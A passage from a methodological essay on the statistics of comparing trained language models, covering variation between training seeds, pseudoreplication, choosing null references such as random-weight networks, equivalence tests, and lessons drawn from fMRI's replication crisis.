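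A t-test has no such floor on its p-value, so it can return 0.001 for three runs against three if the scores within each recipe are close together. But it assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed across runs. Three runs are too few to check this assumption, and some recipes clearly violate it.

### Checkpoints of one run are repeated measurements

Many open models come with dozens of checkpoints from a single training run. Measuring all of them still gives a sample of one run, because each checkpoint develops from the previous one and they all share the same starting weights and early data.

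Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how the Pythia models learn to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Their main regressions for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, use 154 checkpoints of one run as data points. The estimated slope of performance against the logarithm of training time is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.001. This standard error is probably too small because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. An appendix adds nine more runs and a mixed model with a random intercept for each seed. The intercept allows a run's whole curve to lie higher or lower than the others, but the model still treats the remaining deviations at successive checkpoints as independent.

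The nine curves are more convincing than either standard error. In every run, attention to the disambiguating word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. Two runs of the same recipe would therefore have this head in different layers about half the time. A team that trained one model per recipe could find a large and highly significant difference at layer 3 that the recipes did not cause.

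Trott found the same pattern in simpler heads that attend to the previous token. Among runs of the same model size, the growth curves of these heads correlated at 0.99 on average, but the layers in which they formed varied. A claim about when something develops may therefore need fewer runs than a claim about where in the model it forms.

### How much runs of one recipe differ

MultiBERTs, from 2021, was the first large public set of repeated training runs for a language model like BERT. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT-Base, a small model by today's standards, 25 times. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a system's treatment of 60 occupations and the real share of women and men in them. The system's accuracy hardly varied between runs (62.6%, give or take 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

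They also tested two ways of reducing the bias by training on text with swapped pronouns. In the first, they gave each of the 25 finished models some extra training. They could compare each treated model with its own untreated version, and the average fall in correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 was clear (p = 0.001) despite the wide spread between runs. In the second, they trained 25 new models on the altered text from scratch. The correlation was 0.064 lower than with the extra training, but the models in this comparison could not be paired. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Even 25 runs per recipe do not make up for a small set of test items, because adding runs does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items.

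van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the idea to models that generate text, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They list some earlier efforts, including ten runs of Llama-2-7B whose checkpoints are not public. Averages were steady in PolyPythias. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar scores for all seeds. Individual answers to multiple-choice questions were less consistent, with an agreement between seeds of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes combined all layers using learned weights, so their stability concerns how much information a model contains and not which layer contains it. It is compatible with the shifting locations that Trott found.

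Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. If a fifth of all runs were outliers, 36% of comparisons between two recipes with one run each would include at least one outlier.

Repeating a fine-tuning run with new seeds can overturn a conclusion. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Accuracy did not improve, so they spent several weeks building five more training sets. Then they repeated one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The usual error bar for a test with 1,000 questions, 3.4 points either way, does not include variation between seeds, because it covers only the choice of questions.

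Three runs give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. The standard deviation of these three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Two similar scores and one collapse look more like an occasional failure than normally distributed noise, though three runs are too few to tell. The one accuracy effect that Kirouane and Petrocheilos still trust is 6.9 points. This is smaller than the range between seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

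Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement about an image out of three. With a single seed, raising the number of training examples from 2,000 to 2,348 lowered the error rate on 1,000 test items by 1.0 percentage point (95% interval 0.1 to 2.0), which is significant by the usual standard. They then trained both versions again with three fresh seeds. The average error rates were 3.97% with 2,000 examples and 4.03% with 2,348, so the improvement had disappeared. The original interval was calculated correctly, but it described only how the result for those two models would vary with other test items, and gave no information about other training runs.

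These are differences in test scores, and activations may vary more or less between runs. A team has to measure that variation for its own probe, since even within one study the amount of variation depends on the measure. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of answers in the wrong format was 10%, 41% and 3%.

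### What a new seed changes

"We used three seeds" can mean different things, and what the results generalise to depends on which is meant. Several of these studies use LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter.

| Study | What a new seed changes | What all runs share |
|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | all starting weights, order of the training text | text and architecture |
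| van der Wal and colleagues | all starting weights, composition of the training batches | documents and architecture |
| Malhotra and colleagues | the adapter's starting weights, order of the data | the pretrained model |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | the adapter's starting weights, order of the data | the pretrained model |
| Hoque and Hossain | the adapter's starting weights, order of the data, dropout (random switching-off of units) | the pretrained model and the choice of training examples |

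The three fine-tuning studies measure how much results vary when only the last stage of training is repeated. They can support a claim about fine-tuning that pretrained model, but the spread might be different if pretraining had also been repeated.

Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the Pythia runs, report that changing the seed changed the batches as well as the starting weights, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. The variation between these runs therefore includes an effect of data order and can't be attributed to the starting weights alone. Rivière and Trott, who used the same models, instead describe them as trained on an identical sequence of batches.

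Other seeds do not affect training. Hoque and Hossain also report a seed for randomly resampling test items, and changing it would only show whether they had resampled often enough. A seed for generating text matters when a model picks its words at random. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the effects of the training and text-generation seeds by testing every model both with and without random word choice. Without random word choice, any difference between their five runs of a recipe came from the training seed.

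### When one run is enough

If only the model about to be released matters, a claim about that checkpoint is enough, such as "model A represents the property more strongly than model B". The same comparison does not support the claim that "recipe A strengthens the representation". A developer choosing a recipe for the next model needs evidence for that broader claim, because the next model will come from a new training run.

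When researchers credit a recipe with an effect, they normally mean that the effect would recur, and one pair of runs cannot show this. If both runs used the same seed and differed only in the recipe, then switching from recipe B to recipe A did cause the gap between these two models. But almost any change, even reordering the training data, would have produced some gap.

Trott considers a related objection, that automated tools may soon analyse new models so quickly that researchers won't need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, if only to describe the tools' results. Automation would remove much of the need to predict a finished model's internals, but developers would still need predictions when deciding how to train a model, because they cannot analyse it before training it.

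Another defence of using one run per recipe is that some effects are too large for run variation to explain. With a run standard deviation of 0.03, a gap of 0.3 would have a *z* of about 7 even with one run per recipe. For example, none of 1,000 reasoning traces were in Greek before Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuning, but about 98% were afterwards in every model they released. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds each, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that the fine-tuned models would fulfil. In one combination, the share was 0.73 in one run and 0.82 in another, though random word choice probably contributed to the difference. Fine-tuning still raised the share substantially in all four combinations. These data firmly support the claim that fine-tuning lowers safety, but a difference of 0.05 between two datasets would be hard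 to interpret without repeated runs.

This defence requires a rough estimate of the variation between runs, which has to come from repeated runs of something similar. A low spread can also mislead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the share of Greek in their three runs was at its maximum of 100%, where it had little room to vary. The defence does not cover an effect as small as the 0.04 standard deviations in the running example.

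### The cost of more runs

Pretraining is often too expensive to repeat. Each of the 25 MultiBERTs took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and the model is tiny compared with current ones. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Trott concedes that most models have no public seeds, but replies that a question is no less important because it is difficult to investigate. If nobody can repeat a run, the claim has to be limited to the checkpoint studied.

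Fine-tuning smaller models can be done on modest hardware. Malhotra and colleagues did all their training on a single desktop computer. Hoque and Hossain trained 12 additional models on two older graphics cards, and the longest runs took close to 12 hours each. Repeating runs is harder with larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per condition to detect their largest single-run effect reliably, but they lacked the resources to do that many.

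Pairing reduces the number of training runs needed when both recipes can start from the same checkpoints, as the MultiBERTs comparison shows. Pairing also helped with Marosi and Antal's largest models, which have 7 billion parameters. The effect of withholding certain training data differed by 0.31 (on a log-odds scale) between two seeds, but predictions based on other models with the same seed were off by only 0.14. A team can also repeat one recipe several times and assume that the other varies as much. One recipe can be less stable than another, so the report should state this assumption. Kirouane and Petrocheilos do this when they apply their 7.7-point range to other model families.

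Researchers can afford repeated runs with smaller models, and the Pythia runs with different seeds are already trained and public. Results from small models may not extend to large ones, however. In Trott's data, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models, so at least some properties change with size.

### Released models differ in many things at once

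Trott notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes. They also tend to differ in many ways at once, including architecture, size and tokenizer, so repeating the training runs cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Malhotra and colleagues compared four models during fine-tuning. One measure of the activation cloud's shape fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3, the only model that had already been trained to follow instructions. They infer that a model's starting state matters more than its size for the direction of change. But Phi-3 also comes from a different developer than the other three and was trained on different data. If one model out of four behaves differently for an unrelated reason, it will be the instruction-tuned one a quarter of the time. Repeating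 the Phi-3 run with more seeds would not change this figure, because there would still be only one instruction-tuned model. A better test would compare several base models with their own instruction-tuned versions.

Choosing the wrong reference model can reverse a result. In an early draft, Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported that their fine-tuned Qwen model improved from 63.2 to 75.8 on commonsense questions. The 63.2 was the score of the base version of a different model, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS. Qwen's own base version scored 82.4, so fine-tuning had lowered the score by 6.6 points.

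## What a difference between models should be compared with

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's early draft was wrong because it compared a fine-tuned model with the wrong reference. A significance test also needs a reference, called the null distribution, which is the range of results one would get if the claimed difference did not exist. Researchers who compare activations usually take a true gap of exactly zero as their null, often without discussing the choice.

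### Why zero is a poor reference

Two runs of the same training recipe end with different weights, so their average probe scores will differ at least slightly. With enough prompts, a test will therefore reject the hypothesis that the averages are exactly equal. In the running example, a gap of 0.042, which is typical for two runs of one recipe, becomes significant at about 470 prompts. A gap of 0.01 becomes significant at about 8,300 prompts, or at only 770 if the team wrongly treats tokens as independent.

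*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained language models that route each token to a few of many subnetworks, and repeated one configuration with a new seed. The two runs differed in loss (the error in predicting the next token) by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021, so the difference was statistically significant even though only the seed had changed.

A difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version is even less surprising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the two models' activations often differ in a way that reflects the fine-tuning topic, even on the first few tokens of random text. Some of the difference is unrelated to the topic. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on correct answers with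 models fine-tuned on plausible wrong ones, and finds that LoRA fine-tuning substantially changed the activations regardless of what the data contained. A probe that separates a "dishonest" model from its base model may therefore detect only fine-tuning, not dishonesty.

Testing the difference against zero is still useful for a claim about specific checkpoints. It shows whether there are enough prompts to tell which model scores higher, but not whether the gap is unusual.

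### Which reference answers which question

| Compare the result with … | to find out whether … |
|---|---|
| other runs of the same recipe | the gap is larger than retraining alone produces |
| a fine-tune on other data, matched in every other way | the content of the training data matters |
| the same probe fitted to shuffled labels | the activations carry any information about the property |
| the same architecture with random weights | training adds anything to the architecture and the input |
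| a network with only some blocks randomised | the trained blocks add anything to what the rest provides |
| the same activations after a random rotation | the result depends on individual neurons |
| random directions or heads, matched in size or number | the chosen direction or heads are special |

Only the first two rows can support a claim that one recipe differs from another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a rerun with a new seed as the control condition, because it shows what happens when nothing but the seed changes. They had been "comparing interventions against zero". But a few reruns give only a coarse null distribution. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each. On all four measures, the worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one, yet the exact test gave a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three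 runs per method. The paper rightly warns against reading this p-value as a null result.

Beating shuffled labels is much weaker evidence. In one of their EEG tests, Jeon and colleagues predicted emotions from signal strength in five frequency bands, without a neural network. None of 500 refits on shuffled labels did as well (p = 0.002). The recording itself contained the information, so passing the same test would not show that a network's training had achieved anything.

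A random rotation mixes all the coordinates of an activation but preserves lengths and angles. It is a useful control for a claim about single neurons, since it shows how well the best of many arbitrary coordinates would do. It can't serve as a control for an ordinary linear probe, because if the researcher refits the probe after the rotation, the weights rotate too and every score *w·x* stays the same.

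### A randomised network that seems to detect sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after an fMRI study of a dead fish, shows how results can mislead without a randomised control. The researchers randomised all the weights of BERT, an early language model, so that it retained nothing from training. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they correlated the principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

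The correlations are what one would expect from many uncorrected tests, and according to the paper, a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction should remove them. The probe's success is probably genuine, but it doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. Random weights transform words but keep them distinguishable, so a sentence containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb".

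The paper's appendix proposes a test against this mistake. The researcher fits the probe to the trained network and to *B* copies with fresh random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

This controls the false positive rate for any *B*, but the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1). This minimum is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

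With 100 random networks, the test changed how three probing results look:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer was significantly better than the random networks, although the advantage grew in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers contain the information too, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.
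- **Geography.** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to 38% after the random blocks, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than that.

These tests apply to each layer separately. BERT-base has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.0042, which no layer can reach with fewer than 239 random networks. Recording each random network's best layer, as in a max-statistic test, avoids this problem.

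Random networks are less useful for comparing two trained models of the same architecture. Suppose models A and B score *a* and *b*, and random networks average *r*. The difference between the models' gains from training is (*a* − *r*) − (*b* − *r*) = *a* − *b*, so *r* cancels out. The random networks matter when the architectures differ, because each model then has its own *r*.

### How to randomise a network

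Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the kind of randomisation matters. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. One version was the model before its first training step. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active.

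Trained and random models often had similar scores, especially among the larger models. The versions with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained starting point did. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because weights grow or shrink during training. If so, comparing a trained model with its starting point mixes what the model learned with a change in the scale of its weights.

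In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens at deeper layers, but in random models they did not. The description score does not capture this difference, so the similar scores do not show that training taught the models nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Fully trained autoencoders reconstructed activations significantly better than partly randomised ones in all 30 comparisons, but on two more practical measures their advantage was significant in only 41 of 60. The other 19 comparisons may just lack statistical power, since each group had three seeds.

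### Explanations the data cannot tell apart

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability. Estimation error comes from limited data or missing corrections. An explanation is non-identifiable if a competing explanation fits equally well no matter how much data of the same kind the researcher collects.

The paper gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Unit A alone, unit B alone, and the two together each reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Testing more inputs cannot settle which explanation is right, because all three predict the same output for every input. Preferring the simpler explanation cannot settle the choice between A and B either, but an intervention can. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but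 the explanation that only B matters predicts 0.

Averaging within prompts, correcting for many layers, choosing layers on separate data and adding training runs all deal with estimation error, by making an estimate more accurate or describing its uncertainty better. They do not resolve non-identifiability, because the competing explanations predict the same value for the quantity being estimated. For instance, a lower probe score in model B could reflect a weaker representation or a rotated one, and more prompts and runs cannot distinguish between the two. Researchers can distinguish between them by testing each model's direction in both models.

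Interventions do not always single out one explanation of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations in a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Of the ways to map just two candidate algorithms onto the network, 159 passed every intervention test.

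Nobody can count the alternatives this way in a large model, but unstable results can be a sign that they exist. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched GPT-2 Small and two Llama models for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Resampling the data or varying the analysis settings substantially changed the circuits they found. However, instability under resampling could also be estimation error, which more prompts would reduce.

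### Controls vary too

An untrained control, which is the same model with random weights, can change a conclusion about pretraining. In sleep staging, Jeon and colleagues found that five of the six trained EEG models beat the simple frequency-band method, but three of those five scored lower than their untrained versions. Without the control, all five results would have looked like successes for pretraining. The untrained versions also matched or beat the trained models in three of six cases for emotion recognition and in one of six for detecting a brain response to rare events.

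The twin's score depends on its random weights. On three other datasets, scores from two random initializations of the same twin differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. The three sleep models that scored below their twins did so by only 0.024 to 0.035, which is weak evidence that pretraining did harm but good evidence against a large benefit. CBraMod beat its twin by 0.135 on the same task, a difference much harder to attribute to the twin's random weights.

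A single random control can be far more misleading than this. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied attention heads that continue repeated patterns, predicting B after "A B … A". Pythia 1B did this correctly for 4.05% of artificial sequences. When Xu disabled 11 heads that seemed responsible, accuracy fell to zero. As a control, Xu disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and accuracy rose to 36.05%, which at face value means that disabling random heads made the model about nine times as accurate.

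Xu then drew eight more sets of control heads. Their average was 8.02%, with a range from 0.65% to 28.30%. Further experiments found no consistent mechanism behind the 36%. (The "seeds" in this analysis choose the control heads. The trained model was the same throughout.)

The nine draws also affect the main claim about the 11 heads. Removing those heads reduced accuracy to zero, but removing one of the random sets reduced it to 0.65%. Since removing a random set never reduced accuracy to zero, the formula for random networks gives a p-value of 1/10. At least 19 draws would be needed to reach 0.05.

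Xu considers one draw adequate when the control has a small effect, and recommends at least five when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction. But a single draw is not enough to tell whether its effect is typical. In Pythia 1B, one draw could easily have landed near the baseline and hidden the huge spread. Repeating only the controls with surprising results also leaves the convenient results unchecked, so it is safer to decide on the number of draws beforehand.

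### Making the measurements comparable

The two models' scores must also be on the same scale. A probe score *w·x* scales with the length of the activation *x*. If fine-tuning made every activation 10% longer, a fixed probe would show a 10% larger gap between the scores of true and false statements without separating them any better. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation removes this effect, as does using a rank-based measure such as AUROC.

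Fitting a separate probe to each model allows for rotated representations but introduces other differences. Most probes are fitted with a penalty on large weights, and a model with larger activations needs smaller weights to produce the same scores, so the penalty restricts its probe less. Jeon and colleagues prevented this by standardising the activations before fitting. A wider model also gives its probe more dimensions to overfit. Both probes should therefore be trained on the same prompts and tested on the same held-out prompts, and a bootstrap should refit them in every resample.

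The input format can favour one model. CBraMod's developers trained it on 30-second recordings, whereas Jeon and colleagues gave every model windows of about five seconds. The same problem occurs with language models when researchers give a base model prompts with chat markers that only the fine-tuned version has learned to use.

An average over tokens depends on the tokeniser. If one model splits a rare word into four tokens and the other keeps it whole, the word counts four times as much in the first model's average. One solution is to measure both models at the last token of each word, where both have processed the same text, and then average over words.

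Direct measures of similarity between models also need a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines the claim that models represent the world more alike as they grow. CKA, a common similarity measure, ranges from 0 to 1, but unrelated activations score above 0. With 1,000 prompts, pure noise with equal variance in all directions has an expected score of about 0.43 in 768 dimensions and 0.80 in 4,096. The inflation is usually smaller for real activations, which vary along fewer directions, but wider models still tend to look more alike. Deeper models also tend to look more alike if researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from, with 1,024 for two 32-layer models compared with 144 for two 12-layer models.

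Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling how prompts are paired between the two models and recalculating the best match each time. After this correction, the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are nearest neighbours, and the chance level of this measure does not depend on width. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction.

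If the null hypothesis is that two models' representations are unrelated, a comparison of two fine-tuned versions of one base model will easily reject it. To find out whether a training recipe changed the representation, a researcher should instead compare the similarity between models trained with different recipes to the similarity between runs of the same recipe.

### How large a difference matters

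A standardised effect size depends on which standard deviation is in the denominator. In the running example, the gap of 0.04 is 0.04 standard deviations if the team divides by the spread of token differences, 0.09 if it divides by the spread of prompt averages, and 1.3 if it divides by the assumed spread of 0.03 between runs. By the usual conventions, the first two are negligible and the third is very large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports one effect size above 30 and warns against interpreting it in the usual way. It is that large because the denominator is the tiny spread between three repetitions on the same server. Researchers should report the raw gap and name the denominator.

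Researchers should also decide beforehand on the smallest difference that matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets this threshold at 5 percentage points when testing whether the eight models in one group are equivalent, because that group differs from another by 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for thresholds of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chooses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

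Probe scores have no natural unit, so judging the size of a difference requires an outside reference. If the probe serves as a monitor, that reference could be the change in score that would noticeably alter its rate of missed cases. The spread between runs is less suitable because it measures how much scores usually vary, and a smaller difference can still matter. Carmichael tested whether a more complex probe performs the same as a linear one using a margin of 0.03, twice the largest spread among the top three layers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.091 on this measure, so a change of 0.03 would be a third of its score.

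### Claims that training changed nothing

Researchers sometimes want to show that a training method left a representation intact. A non-significant difference cannot establish this, because a study with too few prompts or runs would also produce one. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the gap between the models is small. The researcher chooses a margin Δ and runs two one-sided tests, one against a true gap of −Δ or lower and one against a true gap of Δ or higher. If both are significant at 0.05, the researcher can conclude that the gap lies within the margin. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

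Suppose the team measures a gap of 0.01 with 1,000 prompts and has chosen a margin of 0.05. For these two checkpoints, the standard error is 0.0147 and the interval runs from −0.014 to 0.034, which is within the margin, so they are equivalent. To compare the recipes, the interval must also account for variation between runs. If the team had three runs of each recipe and the average gap were still 0.01, the interval would run from about −0.037 to 0.057, even if the team knew the run variation exactly. The data would then be compatible with both no effect and an effect larger than the margin.

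The result can depend heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compares ten pairs of routing designs. With a margin of 0.02 in loss, five pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. To check that the test can detect real differences, the paper includes another design whose loss was 0.033 lower (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). This design fails the test at 0.03, as it should, but would pass at 0.05, the widest margin in the paper.

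A researcher who did not set a margin in advance can still report which effects the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a nonsignificant effect of −0.088 standard deviations, with data that rule out effects of 0.174 or more in either direction. It calls such figures exclusion bounds and does not claim equivalence, because a margin calculated from the data will always fit them. Where the bound is as wide as 0.427, the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

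Pseudoreplication makes it easier to falsely claim "no change" as well as change. With the original 200 prompts and a gap of 0.01, counting every token as independent would give a 90% interval from −0.006 to 0.026, which fits within a margin of 0.03. The correct interval for the same two checkpoints runs from −0.044 to 0.064.

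## Lessons from fMRI's replication crisis, and where the analogy fails

Researchers who study the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) made versions of all four errors in the running example. They have spent more than two decades finding and correcting these errors, and that history shows which corrections they adopted and how much difference the corrections made.

fMRI tracks brain activity indirectly, through blood. Active tissue receives more oxygenated blood, which changes the magnetic signal by only about 1 to 5%, according to *Functional MRI in the Investigation of Blast-Related Traumatic Brain Injury*, and the change comes mixed with several kinds of noise. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and takes an image of all of them every few seconds. At a resolution of three millimetres there are roughly 50,000 voxels (*Deficient approaches to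 human neuroimaging*). Researchers show people stimuli, such as faces and shapes, and look for voxels where the signal differs between the two.

| fMRI | Comparison of trained models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| voxel | layer, neuron or feature | Both are places to look, but there are far more voxels than layers |
| one image of the brain | token | Both come in correlated series, but only the brain image contains measurement noise |
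| stimulus | prompt | Closely |
| participant | training run | Closely, if there are several runs |
| patients and healthy controls | two recipes | Closely, if each recipe has several runs |

### From fixed effects to random effects

The closest precedent for counting training runs is a change in how fMRI researchers analyse groups of people. Suppose ten people each provide 100 brain images, half taken while they look at faces and half while they look at shapes. A fixed-effects analysis pools all 1,000 images and compares the average difference between faces and shapes with the variation from image to image. A random-effects analysis calculates one difference per person and compares the average of the ten differences with their spread across people.

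Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimated spread. According to FMRIB, Oxford's brain-imaging centre, a fixed-effects analysis of *n* people, with *T_A* and *T_B* images per person in the two conditions, has *n*(*T_A* + *T_B* − 2) degrees of freedom, while a random-effects analysis has *n* − 1. In the example, that is 980 and 9. The fixed-effects analysis only shows whether the difference would recur in more images of the same ten people, though its extra degrees of freedom make it look far more powerful. Phillips (2025), in course slides titled *Random Effect Analysis*, asks students whether a new observation from a new person is likely to fall near the average of the first three, which cannot be judged from the variation within those three people.

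*Methodological Problems in fMRI Studies on Acupuncture* describes how, in a fixed-effects analysis, one person's strong activation can make a whole group appear to respond. Most of the positive findings it reviews on whether acupuncture activates visual and auditory areas came from studies that used a fixed-effects analysis or no group statistics.

The usual replacement is to calculate a summary for each person, then test the summaries across people. In *Mixed-effects and fMRI studies*, Friston, Stephan and colleagues describe this procedure as widely adopted. For trained models, the equivalent is to average the probe scores within each training run, then do a t-test on the averages.

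Friston, Holmes and Worsley (1999), in *How Many Subjects Constitute a Study?*, distinguish claims about what is typical of a population from claims about its average. A small group and a fixed-effects model can support a claim that some qualitative feature of the brain is typical. Quantitative differences, such as those clinical studies look for, require random effects and larger groups. A claim that training recipe A strengthens a representation is quantitative and compares two groups of models, so it resembles the clinical case.

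Researchers who record from monkeys rarely have enough animals for a random-effects test. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, calculate what two animals can show. Suppose the average firing rate doubles in the first animal, an increase of 100%. For a t-test across the two animals to be significant, the increase in the second must be between about 85% and 115%. A larger increase would make the result non-significant, because it would raise the estimated spread faster than the average. Likewise, if a team had two pairs of training runs and the first gap was 0.04, the second would have to be between about 0.034 and 0.046 for the test to be significant.

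Many animal studies instead test each animal separately and count a second significant result as a replication. Fries and Maris evaluate this with a method called conjunction analysis. Suppose a share γ of the population has the effect, the test always detects it, and the test gives a false positive in 5% of the others. The chance that all *N* animals are significant is then

[0.05 + 0.95γ]*ᴺ*

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for γ gives a lower bound on the share of the population with the effect. The bound is 0.18 for two animals and 0.34 for three. It first exceeds one half with five animals and reaches 0.9 with 30.

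For training runs, the bound must reach at least one half to be informative. With enough prompts, almost every pair of runs differs significantly, and if the recipes have the same average effect, A will come out ahead in about half the pairs. Two or three pairs that all favour A therefore say little about the recipes. Five pairs that all favour A raise the bound to 0.53, and a one-sided sign test is also significant, with a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03.

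Two training runs cannot establish an effect of the recipe, but a second run can show that the first was a fluke, as Hoque and Hossain's retrained models did. Fries and Maris conclude that journals should accept studies of a single animal because a second animal adds so little, but that conclusion goes too far for training runs.

Cost probably explains much of why human fMRI moved to random-effects analysis while animal research lagged. Fries and Maris note that fMRI researchers reconsidered sample size partly because scanners had become widely available. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Fine-tuning is closer to human fMRI, since a team can often afford another run, while pretraining a large model is closer to monkey research.

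### Stimuli are a sample too

Even after fMRI researchers began treating people as a sample, they kept treating stimuli as fixed. With enough people, a study that shows everyone the same ten nouns and ten verbs can establish that those nouns produce different responses from those verbs, but the difference may not hold for nouns and verbs in general. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, examined 100 randomly chosen experiments and found 63 where researchers should have modelled the stimuli as a sample. They knew of no earlier fMRI experiment that had modelled both people and stimuli as samples.

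Westfall and colleagues reanalysed data from 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. When they treated the stimuli as fixed, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes with a *z* of 26, and more to angry than to fearful faces with a *z* of 3.3. When they allowed the response to vary from one stimulus to the next, these values fell to 2.8 and 0.7. The estimated responses hardly changed, so the values fell almost entirely because the uncertainty grew. In the new model, the choice of stimuli accounted for about 99% of the variance of the estimated difference between faces and shapes.

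Scanning more people would not have solved this, just as adding prompts does not make up for having few training runs. A comparison within the same study suggests that more stimuli would have helped. The average *z* across brain regions fell only from 8.47 to 8.12 in a condition where participants solved arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, but from 4.83 to 2.67 in one where nearly everyone heard the same six stories.

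The new model may correct slightly too much when stimuli are few. In simulations with 16 stimuli that all produced the same response, it reduced effects by about 18% when it should not have changed them, but that is far too little to explain a drop from 26 to 2.8. More surprisingly, the difference between faces and shapes was no longer significant in the fusiform face area, a region known for responding to faces, where *z* had been 31. Westfall and colleagues explain that the region responds so differently to individual faces that 20 of them give an imprecise average. A probe that reacts strongly to the details of each prompt could show the same pattern, with large scores and little evidence of a general difference.

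fMRI researchers treated people as a sample and stimuli as fixed. Interpretability studies that average within prompts tend to have the reverse problem, because they treat prompts as a sample and training runs as fixed. To support a claim about training recipes that covers prompts in general, a study has to treat both runs and prompts as samples, as Sellam and colleagues did with runs and occupations.

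### The dead salmon and the cluster failure

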